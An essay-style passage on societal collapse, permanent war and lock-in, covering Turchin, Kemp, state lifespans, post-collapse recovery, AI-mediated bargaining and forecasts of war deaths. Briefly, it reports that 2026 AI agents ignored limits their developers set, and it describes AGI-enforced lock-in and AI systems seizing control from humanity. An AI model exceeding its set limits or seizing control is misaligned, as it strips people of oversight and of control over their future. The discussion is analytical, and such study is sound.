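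AI could also reduce political stress. If economic growth from AI halved fiscal distress while the other two quantities rose as before, the index would fall to 91% of its original value. This may be too optimistic, because the formula lets strong government finances offset widespread anger. Iran's government had large oil revenues when a revolution overthrew it in 1979. Goldstone's formula also gives all three quantities equal weight for simplicity, and a doubled index does not mean that revolution is twice as likely.

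In 2010, Turchin used the theory to forecast growing instability in the United States over the next decade. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, found that anti-government demonstrations and riots increased dramatically there, in Britain and in several other western European countries. Because the forecast was published in advance, its success is some evidence for the theory. But it covered only one decade, Turchin was judging his own forecast, and the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones could also explain the unrest. None of these countries collapsed, so the index is better evidence about unrest than about collapse. Governments can also lower the stress before it causes a revolution, as Britain's did with the reform of 1832.

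### Extraction and brittle states

Kemp blames collapse on domination by elites. He uses the term "Goliath" for a society in which some people control others' labour and resources, largely through violence. Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame* that Kemp thinks Goliaths grow where rulers can seize and store a resource such as grain, keep the best weapons for themselves, and stop people from leaving. The elites then compete for status and take more from everyone else, until a rebellion, drought or other shock brings the society down.

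The history of Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Turkey that began about 9,000 years ago, seems consistent with the idea that inequality contributes to collapse, but it is weak evidence. Economists estimate that inequality there doubled within three centuries, and people abandoned the settlement within the next few centuries. Other causes had plenty of time to contribute. Inequality also grows in many societies that survive, so finding it before a collapse proves little without a comparison to equally unequal societies that lasted.

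*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models how a state could collapse suddenly. In the model, factions either accept the political order or bear the losses of rebelling. A little discontent is usually harmless, but it can bring down the state once political inequality has built up. The modelled state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they tested how sensitive the model was to its assumptions instead of checking it against real cases.

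Data centres, autonomous weapons and digital surveillance could meet all three of Kemp's conditions. He warns of a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithms crush democracy. If the historical pattern held, such a regime would be fragile. But automated armies would remove much of what made past rulers vulnerable, so AI could make an extractive state last longer.

AI could instead weaken elite control if many people had access to it. Kemp wants randomly chosen citizens to decide major questions after hearing from experts, and AI could help those citizens understand technical evidence. That would work only if they could trust the AI's explanations, which the companies that build it might have reasons to distort.

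### How long states last

By Kemp's figures, states lasted 326 years on average, but empires larger than a million square kilometres lasted only 155. If the risk of ending were the same every year, a typical state would have a 26 percent chance of ending within a century, and an empire that large would have a 48 percent chance.

Factors other than elite greed may cause large empires to end sooner. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer model of farming states in the Old World. In the model, internal crises ended 30 percent of states, and rivals annexed the rest. Internal crises ended all of the largest empires because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them first.

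Researchers also disagree about whether states become weaker with age:

- Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off. They studied 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.
- Samuel Arbesman studied 42 ancient empires and found that the risk did not depend on age.
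- *Theories and Models* describes the opposite idea, that a society which has already lasted a long time can expect to last longer still.

The study by Scheffer and colleagues is the largest of these, but it does not show why states weaken. They suggest growing complexity, inequality, extractive institutions and environmental damage as possible reasons, so their result would fit either Tainter's account or Kemp's.

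The larger problem is that most of the recorded state endings were not societal collapses. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) covers more than 440 states and takes its dates from rough agreement among experts. It counts a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another as an ending, along with Rome's change from republic to empire. If one in five endings were a societal collapse and states lasted 326 years on average, a society would face collapse only about once every 1,600 years.

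The database may also miss the cases that matter most. Kemp left out 30 societies because experts disagreed about their dates or about whether they were states at all. They include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), whose supposed collapses are among the best known. Survivorship bias probably makes the average lifespan too high as well, because small states that fell quickly often left few records.

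### Collapse or transformation?

Some archaeologists think "collapse" is often the wrong word. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, challenges Jared Diamond's popular book *Collapse* (2005), which argues that several societies failed by damaging their environment. The critics stress how much continued. For example, many Maya cities in the southern lowlands emptied from the eighth to the tenth century, but others farther north flourished, and millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

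The critics have a particularly strong case on Rapa Nui. Diamond argued that the islanders cut down their forests and caused their own population to crash. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who contributed to *Questioning Collapse*, instead attribute much of the deforestation to rats and the deaths to European diseases and slave raids. An ancient DNA study by J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) found no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived.

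Diamond replied that it makes no sense to call a society resilient if most of its people vanish or it loses writing and government for centuries. His reply is fair for the southern Maya lowlands, where the survival of a language would have done little to help people whose city had run out of food. Losses on that scale are a societal collapse even if a culture survives.

The causes of even well-studied collapses remain uncertain. The historian Alexander Demandt counted 210 explanations that scholars had offered for the fall of Rome. With so many to choose from, a writer can find support in Rome's fall for almost any theory of collapse, including one about AI.

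### Three cases

The Late Bronze Age, the western Roman Empire and Somalia show how much collapses differ:

| | What people lost | What returned, and when | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, around 1200 BCE | The Hittite Empire, the Greek palaces, much long-distance trade, and writing in Greece | Writing returned to Greece after about 400 years | Phoenician traders, and perhaps Greeks who no longer had to supply a palace |
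| Western Roman Empire, fifth century | A single government and army, and much of the trade and city life | Western Europe probably had no city of a million people again until about 1800 | Germanic rulers, and perhaps farmers who paid less tax |
| Somalia, 1991 | The central government | A new federal government formed in 2012, but it has never controlled the whole country | Many ordinary people, on several measures of welfare |

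The Bronze Age states traded closely with one another, so trouble in one could spread to the rest. Scholars have blamed the collapse on drought, earthquakes, invaders, revolts and broken trade routes, and many now think several of these struck together. The losses were uneven. Egypt survived, though weakened, and Assyria later built a larger empire than before. Greece lost writing because only a small group of palace scribes had used it, mostly for accounts, and nobody had a reason to teach it after the palaces burned.

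Wismayer writes that the end of the Greek palaces opened the way to the early democracy of Athens. That may be true, but democracy came about 700 years later, so it didn't benefit the people who lived through the collapse.

The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000. Kemp compares two people who lived through the empire's decline. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 might have grown up in a prosperous market town and seen coins, large towns and Roman officials disappear by the age of 60. An aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes.

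Kemp also argues that Roman rule was bad for people's health. By the end of the western empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if an earlier trend had continued, and heights in the Mediterranean began to rise again only after Rome's decline. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins points to losses that also affected ordinary households, such as good pottery and tiled roofs. Both could be right, since peasants might have eaten better while living in worse houses.

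Skeletons can also mislead, because the same mark on a tooth can indicate either that someone was hardy enough to survive childhood hunger or that the hunger did lasting damage. *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England* examined people who died between about 1000 and 1540. Among those who died before 30, people with signs of severe childhood hunger had lived longer than people without them, but among those who died later, people with these signs had shorter lives.

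Written records have the opposite bias, because elites produced most of them. An Egyptian text about the fall of the Old Kingdom more than 4,000 years ago describes a world in ruins, but one of its complaints is that poor people now own beds. Kemp notes that the graves of ordinary people became richer in this period and that archaeologists have found little evidence of mass starvation.

In Somalia, rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre in 1991. Kemp reports that a decade later, deaths of mothers in childbirth had fallen by 30 percent, infant mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by almost 20 percent. Somalia improved more than its neighbours on most measures, although school enrolment and literacy fell. Kemp concludes that Somalis were better off without a state.

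That conclusion is too strong. A famine in 1992 killed more than 200,000 people, and comparing the years before the famine with the years after it leaves out those deaths. Barre's government had also been fighting rebels since the 1980s, so its last years are a low baseline for comparison. Somalia's conflict has now continued for 35 years, so it is an example of lasting conflict as well as state collapse. Somaliland, in the north, built its own government and has been much more peaceful, which suggests that people can benefit from escaping a bad government and still need a better one.

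### Recovery from heavy losses

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351. England's population did not return to its earlier level until the seventeenth century. Yet no major European state collapsed, and England and France resumed the Hundred Years' War within a decade.

Survivors gained because the plague left fields, tools and buildings intact. With fewer workers, each could demand more, and English labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the next century, although parliament tried to hold them down by law. The historian Stuart Borsch argues that Egypt's economy suffered instead, because too few people remained to maintain the irrigation canals. A modern economy is more like Egypt's in this respect, since power grids and water systems need constant skilled work. AI and robots could do some of that work after an epidemic, if they could keep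 running without the people who normally supply and repair them.

Germany and Japan recovered much faster after 1945. Income per person roughly halved in Japan, but it was back to its prewar level in both Japan and West Germany by about the mid-1950s. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) found that most of the Japanese cities destroyed by American bombing returned to their earlier relative size within about 15 years. Nagasaki's population was back to its prewar trend by about 1960 and Hiroshima's by about 1975.

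After World War II, Germany had no central government, and the Allies governed in its place. Bombing had destroyed much of its housing but a smaller share of its industrial machinery, and millions of skilled people survived. The United States provided Germany and Japan with food, money, military protection and a market for exports. Their recoveries show that a society can recover from terrible destruction if enough skills and equipment survive and a strong outside country wants to help. They are much weaker evidence about recovery from a disaster that struck every strong country at once.

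### What is different now

Modern societies can fall further than ancient ones. Even at Rome's height, about 90 percent of its people lived in the countryside and worked the land, so many could feed themselves when trade failed. Today most people live in cities, and Kemp notes that wheat, rice and maize provide about two-thirds of the world's food energy. Growing and moving that food takes fuel, fertiliser and working payment systems. Trade lets a country with a poor harvest buy from abroad, but it also exposes importers to failures elsewhere.

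Nuclear weapons could destroy many of the places where recovery might begin within hours. When Rome fell, China and the Maya cities were too far away to be affected. The world now has around 10,000 stockpiled warheads, and some can reach any continent. These facts alone don't establish whether a nuclear war or another global disaster could prevent recovery altogether.

People also store far more knowledge than they did in 1200 BCE. More than 80 percent of the world's population can read, and libraries on every continent hold copies of the same textbooks, so the disappearance of one institution would not end literacy as it did in Greece. Practical skills are easier to lose than written knowledge. In the 2000s the United States struggled for years to make Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records of the process and most of the people who knew it had left.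 The skills needed to make advanced chips may be similarly easy to lose, since few companies have them.

People could use a small AI model stored on a laptop to learn how to purify water or repair a generator after the internet failed. Printed manuals would still be valuable, because the model would need electricity and a working computer, and users might not recognise a dangerous mistake. Fewer people would be able to correct such mistakes if AI had already replaced most engineers and technicians.

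Some of the world's about 200 states produce enough food and energy to support their people through a long break in trade. They could rebuild and also help others, as the United States helped other countries after 1945. But if they all relied on the same few AI models, a single fault could leave none of them able to help. Using different suppliers would cost more in normal years but reduce this danger.

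## What could make conflict or collapse permanent

Greece regained writing and western Europe its great cities, though both took centuries. To be permanent, a war, tyranny or collapse would have to outlast everything that normally ends one.

### The arithmetic of persistence

If a condition has the same chance, h, of ending each year, it lasts 1/h years on average, and its chance of still holding after T years is (1 − h)^T.

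| Chance of ending each year | Average length | Chance of lasting 30 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 4% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 100 years | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

A war with a 1 percent yearly chance of ending would probably last a generation, but it would almost certainly be over within 1,000 years. A war would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if its yearly chance of ending were about 1 in 1.4 million.

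Most wars and regimes can end in several ways. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2 percent chance each year of falling to each of five causes: the ruler's death, bankruptcy, mutiny, a change of heart and foreign attack. Together these give it a 9.6 percent chance of ending each year, so it lasts about 10 years on average. If AI removed four of the causes, the average would rise to 50 years, which is long but far from permanent.

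The yearly chance may also fall over time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls one version of this "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 years to secure another 40. If it had a 10 percent chance of losing power in each stage, with each twice as long as the last, it would still have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years. If the risk also halved with each stage, the government would have an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

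Holding power does not necessarily make it easier to keep. Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states' risk of ending rose over about their first two centuries. The argument that rulers could entrench themselves therefore depends on AI giving them tools that earlier rulers lacked.

### What enduring rivalries suggest

Few hostile relationships between states last long. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classed only 63, about 5 percent, as enduring. In an enduring rivalry, two states, such as India and Pakistan, keep confronting each other for about 20 years or more.

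Enduring rivalries seem to become more likely to end the longer they last. *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998) found this pattern in a study of 63 of them. For illustration, if rivalries had a constant 2 percent yearly chance of ending, 36 percent would last 50 years and 13 percent would last a century. If the chance instead started near zero and rose by 0.08 percentage points a year, about as many would last 50 years, but only 2 percent would last a century.

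The study found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of a conflict's end. Its results on outside security threats and political shocks depended on the measures used. The end dates are also uncertain, because two states can stop clashing years before they settle their dispute.

Goertz and Diehl called political shocks a "modest necessary condition" for enduring rivalries to begin and end. World wars, civil wars and national independence had the strongest effects. The arrival of advanced AI could be another such shock, and might end some rivalries and start others. Later, AI could make such shocks rarer. Forethought expects new inventions to disrupt society less once most possible discoveries have been made, and expects better forecasting to save leaders from many mistakes. If rivalries need a shock to end, those that remain might persist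 in a more predictable world.

### Which endings AI could remove

Conflicts have usually ended because people died, ran out of resources, refused to fight or changed their minds. AI could interfere with each of these:

| Ending | Example | How AI could prevent it | What might still end the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader dies | Angola's rebels signed a ceasefire six weeks after soldiers killed their leader, Jonas Savimbi, in 2002 | Longer lives, or an AI that continues the leader's policies | Followers may not obey a copy |
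| Exhaustion | Iran and Iraq stopped fighting in 1988 | Automated armies and factories | Machines still need energy and materials |
| Defection | German sailors refused to put to sea in October 1918 | Weapons that obey without question | Engineers or hackers may change their instructions |
| Changed beliefs | Mikhail Gorbachev stopped using force to keep eastern Europe communist | AI systems with fixed goals, or citizens whose rulers choose their values | Leaders may still want to reconsider |

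Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him, and filling the government, police and army with copies. It thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Stalin wanted power for himself and killed many colleagues he distrusted. Unless the copies wanted one particular Stalin to rule, each might try to take his place. Copying a ruler's mind would preserve his ambition as well as his policies, so an AI built to serve a fixed set of rules would be safer for someone who wanted the regime to last.

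### AGI and lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could allow an institution to pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Forethought explains how a dominant power could use their method to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of the police and army, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
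3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it restarts the original to check that they still have the same goals.

Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of society locked in once far fewer outcomes remain likely. A locked-in feature can be a cycle, such as Forethought's example of repeated booms and busts. A society could similarly lock itself into repeated wars and truces.

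The claim about preserving information is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose a stored copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each year. A single copy would last 1,000 years on average. If the institution kept five copies, compared them every year and restored the version most of them shared, it would lose the original only if three failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 100 million years. As with submarines, this assumes that the copies fail independently. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a fault that ruined all five would cut the average to about 10,000 years.

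Training the AGI to follow a complex constitution reliably is a harder problem. Current methods can't do it, since in 2026 leading companies' agents repeatedly ignored limits their developers had set. If training went slightly wrong, the institution would preserve the mistake as faithfully as the goals its founders intended.

Even a perfectly preserved AGI would have to apply old rules to situations their writers never imagined. If someone restarted the original after 1,000 years, it would know nothing about what had happened since. It would have to learn about those years from the same systems it was supposed to check, and they could mislead it.

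The institution would also need protection from outsiders. Forethought suggests that a single country could lock in its own system without ruling the world, but only if it could keep its share of world power. It seems easier to assume that rulers would want this kind of permanence than that they could achieve it. Rulers have often tried to make their beliefs permanent, as Pope Innocent III did when he launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France.

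### Permanent domination and permanent war

A decisive victory could end war between states, because a single ruler of the world would have no foreign enemies. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a change from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. They warn that a superintelligence could end up at the top of that hierarchy. If people or machines ruled the world without effective opposition, peace could come with permanent tyranny.

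Domination could also begin as a safety measure. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin describes governments that introduce intense surveillance to stop rogue groups from using dangerous AI, then keep expanding it. Forethought adds that a future dictator might not need surveillance if he could design AI citizens, and perhaps people's children, to support him.

Permanent domination seems more plausible than permanent war. Both sides in a war lose something every year, so the reward for ending it keeps growing. A war could last forever only if neither side could win, both could keep fighting, and something always prevented a settlement. A tyrant, by contrast, gains from continuing to rule, and the people who would benefit from a change lack the power to bring one about.

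A balance between automated powers could meet the first two conditions. If defence remained much easier than attack, even weak states could keep their territory indefinitely, as Forethought points out. The result might be no worse than an armed peace, but strong defences against conquest do not always stop bombing or cyberattacks. The war in Ukraine shows how long two armies can hurt each other without either advancing far.

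Fixed instructions could prevent a settlement. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army officer in the Philippines, kept fighting after the Second World War ended because he did not believe it was over. He surrendered in 1974, after his former commander relieved him of duty. An automated army whose commanders had died might have nobody left who could order it to stop. Governments could reduce this danger by giving military systems orders that expire, and by letting several surviving officials end an operation.

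Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a single dominant power would seem to reduce the risk of conflict. But he notes that this applies only once that power is dominant, and that scholars disagree about which distributions of power are safest. Helping one country become dominant in order to prevent a war could start that war.

### How bargaining between AI systems could fail

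If governments let AI systems negotiate for them, the systems could still have private information or be unable to make believable promises, which are problems Fearon described. Clifton adds that AI systems lack some of the signals people evolved, such as visible anger, which can help show that a threat is serious.

Stakes that seem indivisible should be the easiest obstacle to overcome. Clifton uses an example from Powell in which both sides trust a simulator to estimate who would win a war. In the earlier bargaining example, where A has a 60 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Letting one run of the simulator decide who gets the whole territory is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. The loser must still hand over the territory, so the commitment problem remains.

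Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay showed that a reliably peaceful settlement must satisfy each side even if it is as strong as it could possibly be. Suppose each side might secretly be strong enough to expect a 65 percent chance of winning. If war would inflict losses on each side equal to 10 percent of the value in dispute, each must receive at least 55 percent, and the two shares add up to more than the total. If those losses are 15 percent or more, a peaceful division is possible. AI that reduced the losses from war could therefore rule out a settlement that would otherwise have worked.

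Threats can also make disaster likely over many disputes, even if the risk in each is small. Imagine that two AI systems each decide whether to commit to attacking unless the other gives way. If only one commits, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both commit, each loses 10, and if neither does, nothing changes. If they cannot coordinate, then in equilibrium each commits 10 percent of the time. The chance that both commit is then 1 percent in any one dispute, but the chance that this happens at least once in 100 disputes is 63 percent. If each stood to lose 100 instead of 10, they would commit less often, and the chance per dispute would fall to 1 in 10,000.

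The side that commits first has the advantage, because the other must then give way or suffer a disaster. This can lead to what the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called a commitment race, in which each side hurries to commit first. Openness can make the race better or worse. Monitoring might reveal a doomsday machine before it is finished, but a government also has more reason to build one if its rival can see it.

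Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which a system threatens to attack only if the other refuses a fair division. This fails if the two disagree about what is fair, for example if one insists on 60 percent and the other refuses to give more than half. Committing to a negotiating procedure with several rounds of offers would leave more room for such differences.

He also discusses "surrogate goals". A system that might face threats against people could adopt an extra goal, such as protecting a worthless object, and treat harm to the object as seriously as harm to the people. If the object were slightly easier to threaten, a blackmailer would target it instead, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. This would work only if the blackmailer believed the new goal was real and the goal didn't make blackmail so attractive that threats became more common.

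### Commitments that others can check

AI systems might be able to make promises that people cannot, because others could inspect their code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program. A player can submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a program that cheats.

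This solution is fragile, since two programs that differed by a single space would not cooperate. A player might also show one program and secretly run another. Clifton hopes that cryptographic methods, which can prove a fact without revealing the secrets behind it, could help solve that problem.

Forethought proposes that two countries build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them. If each could verify that the other's systems obeyed the treaty, a rising power could credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, and its rival would have much less reason to start a preventive war. For this to work, researchers would need to understand how AI systems work far better than they do today. The same method would also make blackmailers' threats easier to believe. A treaty with an expiry date, or one that both countries could agree to change, would reduce the risk of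 locking in a mistake.

### Conflict in space

Moving into space could protect people from a disaster on Earth, but it could also give them new ways to fight. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that large-scale settlement would make catastrophic war more likely. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Colonies could develop different interests from Earth and eventually become biologically different. Colonists might also struggle to resist a tyrant who controlled the air supply.

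Émile Torres extended this kind of argument to other stars, where distance would prevent one government from keeping order. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied that this picture of constant hostility is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Distance gives both views some support. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so misunderstandings would be hard to clear up, but colonies that far apart would also have fewer reasons to quarrel.

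Forethought thinks star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. Occupying a system would certainly be difficult for an attacker that had travelled for decades, but damaging it might not be. A 1,000-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, far more than all of today's nuclear weapons combined. If systems were hard to conquer but easy to damage, a war between their settlers could last a very long time.

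The greatest danger from a race to settle other stars may come before anyone leaves, because governments would have a strong motive to stop a rival's launch if the first claims lasted forever. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. Each could carry an AGI and robots to start building an industry. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it has no enforcement body and no rules for sharing out other stars. Countries would probably find it easier to reach an agreement while nobody knew who would be able to launch first.

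### Whether a collapse could be unrecoverable

A collapse becomes permanent if people die out or never regain what they lost. Toby Ord, a philosopher, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that survivors would probably rebuild. Isolated peoples have created civilisations independently at least seven times, and modern survivors would start with advantages that those peoples lacked:

- **Population.** Luisa Rodriguez examined disasters that included the loss of 99.99 percent of humanity, which would leave about 800,000 people, and still thought extinction unlikely. If they formed 8,000 groups of 100 and each group had only a 1 percent chance of lasting, about 80 groups would last on average. A threat that reached every group, such as years of darkness and cold, would make this calculation too hopeful.
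- **Knowledge.** Books and working examples would spare survivors from having to discover germs or electricity again.
- **Farming.** Survivors would have crops and animals that took thousands of years to breed. Some modern seeds do not produce reliable crops when farmers replant them, so older varieties and seed banks would be important.
- **Materials and fuel.** Ruined cities contain metal that people could reuse, and Ord notes that abandoned mines would make some coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century. The world has about a trillion tonnes of known coal reserves. Even 1 percent of that would last more than 160 years at the rate at which Britain mined coal around 1850.

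Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophes, also thinks that a collapse would be unlikely to end in extinction or permanent loss. Martin similarly sees no obvious way that any gradual decay caused by AI could lead to permanent ruin, except through the spread of extremely dangerous weapons. In one of his scenarios, a computer virus spreads through AI systems around the world and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services, but experts slowly rebuild the systems.

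The case for recovery is stronger for farming than for industry. Several peoples invented farming independently, but the Industrial Revolution began only once, so nobody knows how much it depended on luck or unusual conditions. Where coal was scarce, survivors might need to use charcoal and water power. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, so that is possible, but the supply of wood would limit how much iron survivors could make.

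Even a slow recovery would keep a collapse from being permanent, provided people survive long enough. Suppose that each year a collapsed world has a 0.1 percent chance of rebuilding industry and a 0.01 percent chance of extinction. It then has about a 91 percent chance of recovering before people die out. If dangers left over from the collapse halved the yearly chance of recovery and made extinction five times as likely, the overall chance of recovery would fall to 50 percent.

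### What surviving machines would change

Most autonomous weapons would not remain dangerous for long without people to maintain them, because their batteries would fail and they would run out of fuel and ammunition. Simple weapons might last longer. Parts of northern France are still closed because of shells from the First World War. Neither kind of weapon would prevent recovery everywhere. Automated factories that could mine materials, generate power and replace lost weapons without people would be a much greater threat, but nobody has built one.

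An engineered disease could outlast any drone if it survived in animals. Knowledge of how to make such weapons might also survive, so a recovering society could suffer the same disaster again. AI models that helped people grow food and repair machines might also help them build weapons.

Working AI could speed up recovery, but it could also give great power to the first group that restarted a data centre. If that group used AI to rule the other survivors, the collapse might end in permanent domination. An AI system that could run its own industry might do the same without human support. Forethought expects that AI systems that took control from humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Industry would then recover, but people would not regain control of their future.

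## Estimates of how likely this is

Nobody has observed a permanent war or a worldwide collapse, so estimates of their likelihood have to start from ordinary wars, for which researchers have about two centuries of usable records.

### Why a few wars cause most of the deaths

The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many. Both figures come from a database of 95 wars used in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). Statisticians call this distribution of deaths heavy-tailed because extreme cases are far more common than they are for something like human height.

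About half of the 95 wars caused more than about 7,000 deaths. Above that size, wars roughly follow a power law, in which wars at least ten times as large are about 30 percent as common. This pattern implies an expected 0.8 wars as large as the Second World War between 1823 and 2003, and there was one. As a rough calculation, if the pattern continued, the chance of another war that large within a century would be about 36 percent. Uncertainty about the power law alone widens this to between 23 and 54 percent.

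Clauset and colleagues found that large wars mostly start small and grow because the fighting intensifies, not because they last unusually long. With each extra year of war, there is about a 10 percent chance that yearly deaths will double and a 1 percent chance that they will rise tenfold or more. Yearly deaths are about as likely to fall as to rise, although very large civil wars, unlike wars between states, tend to become less deadly.

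AI that speeds up decisions could produce more very large wars even if it did not favour escalation over restraint, because a war could go through more steps before it ended. Suppose that a war is equally likely to double or halve in intensity at each step. The chance that it is at least 16 times as intense as when it began is 6 percent after four steps and 14 percent after eight.

### Whether the long peace is real

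The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run because of stronger states, trade and changing values. He measured deaths relative to population, so war counts as less dangerous if the world's population doubles and the number of deaths stays the same.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed with Pinker in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force when they had the opportunity, and how many people died relative to the populations of the countries fighting. He found that states became less likely to use force only after the Cold War ended, and that wars had not become less deadly. Pinker and Braumoeller could both be right, because an average person can be safer even if the next war could be as deadly as any before it.

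Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the relative peace since 1945 could be luck, and found the record consistent with a model in which the risk of war never changes. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he says the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the sizes and dates of wars alone could show a real change. One reason is that the earlier power law implies a war as large as the Second World War about once every 220 years, so 80 years without one would be unremarkable.

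The risk of war may still have changed in 1945. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) acknowledges that the small number of wars makes any change hard to detect. Nuclear deterrence may have reduced the risk substantially, and evidence about how leaders behaved in past crises could show this sooner than a count of wars.

### Conflict in 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in any year since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths and so counted as wars.

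Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). Russia's war against Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of the 2025 deaths. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same database but puts the 2025 total above 255,000, so the count is uncertain.

The rise in deaths came from deliberate attacks on civilians, not high-technology warfare. These attacks killed about 76,500 people, more than five times as many as in 2024, largely because of the massacres in El Fasher in Sudan. That increase of more than 61,000 is larger than the rise in total deaths, so deaths from all other organised violence combined fell slightly.

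Researchers cannot yet tell from these figures whether AI makes war more likely. Many of the disputes, such as the one between India and Pakistan, are much older than modern AI, and nobody can observe how the same year would have gone without it. The effect would also have to be very large to stand out. If AI raised the average number of conflicts between states from 8 to 8.8 a year, and each year's count varied independently, researchers would need about a century of data from before the change and another from after it to distinguish the rise from chance.

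### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

Forecasters can consider new dangers that the historical record leaves out. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, answered between March and May 2024. The researchers also surveyed members of the public:

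| Group | Number of people | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| The public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

The gap between 1 and 5 percent matters a great deal over long periods. If the specialists' risk stayed constant, a catastrophe would become more likely than not after about 280 years. At the superforecasters' rate, that would take about 1,400 years.

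The study's closest measure of AI's contribution came from a question about a policy under which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree on how to assess AI in nuclear command systems and stop using high-risk models there. The median specialist thought this would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 7 percent. Many specialists therefore seem to have considered AI in command systems a real but minor part of the danger. Learning that missile submarines would become easier to detect by 2030 would not have changed the median participant's forecast, while a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would have roughly doubled it.

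These numbers are better treated as informed opinion than as measurements. Williams and colleagues note that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. About a third of the specialists and superforecasters gave at least one answer that contradicted another of their answers or their own explanation. The respondents also answered before the AI systems of 2026 existed and before New START expired.

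In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about several kinds of catastrophe, including whether nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10 percent. The median estimate of the chance of this happening by 2100 was 8 percent among 12 nuclear specialists and 4 percent among 88 superforecasters. The superforecasters' median estimate for 2050 was 1.8 percent.

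That last figure is hard to reconcile with the 2024 study. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a higher probability to the loss of 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people, than superforecasters in 2024 gave to 10 million deaths. The extra five years explain only a small part of the difference. Two groups of superforecasters can evidently disagree by more than the effect many people expect AI to have.

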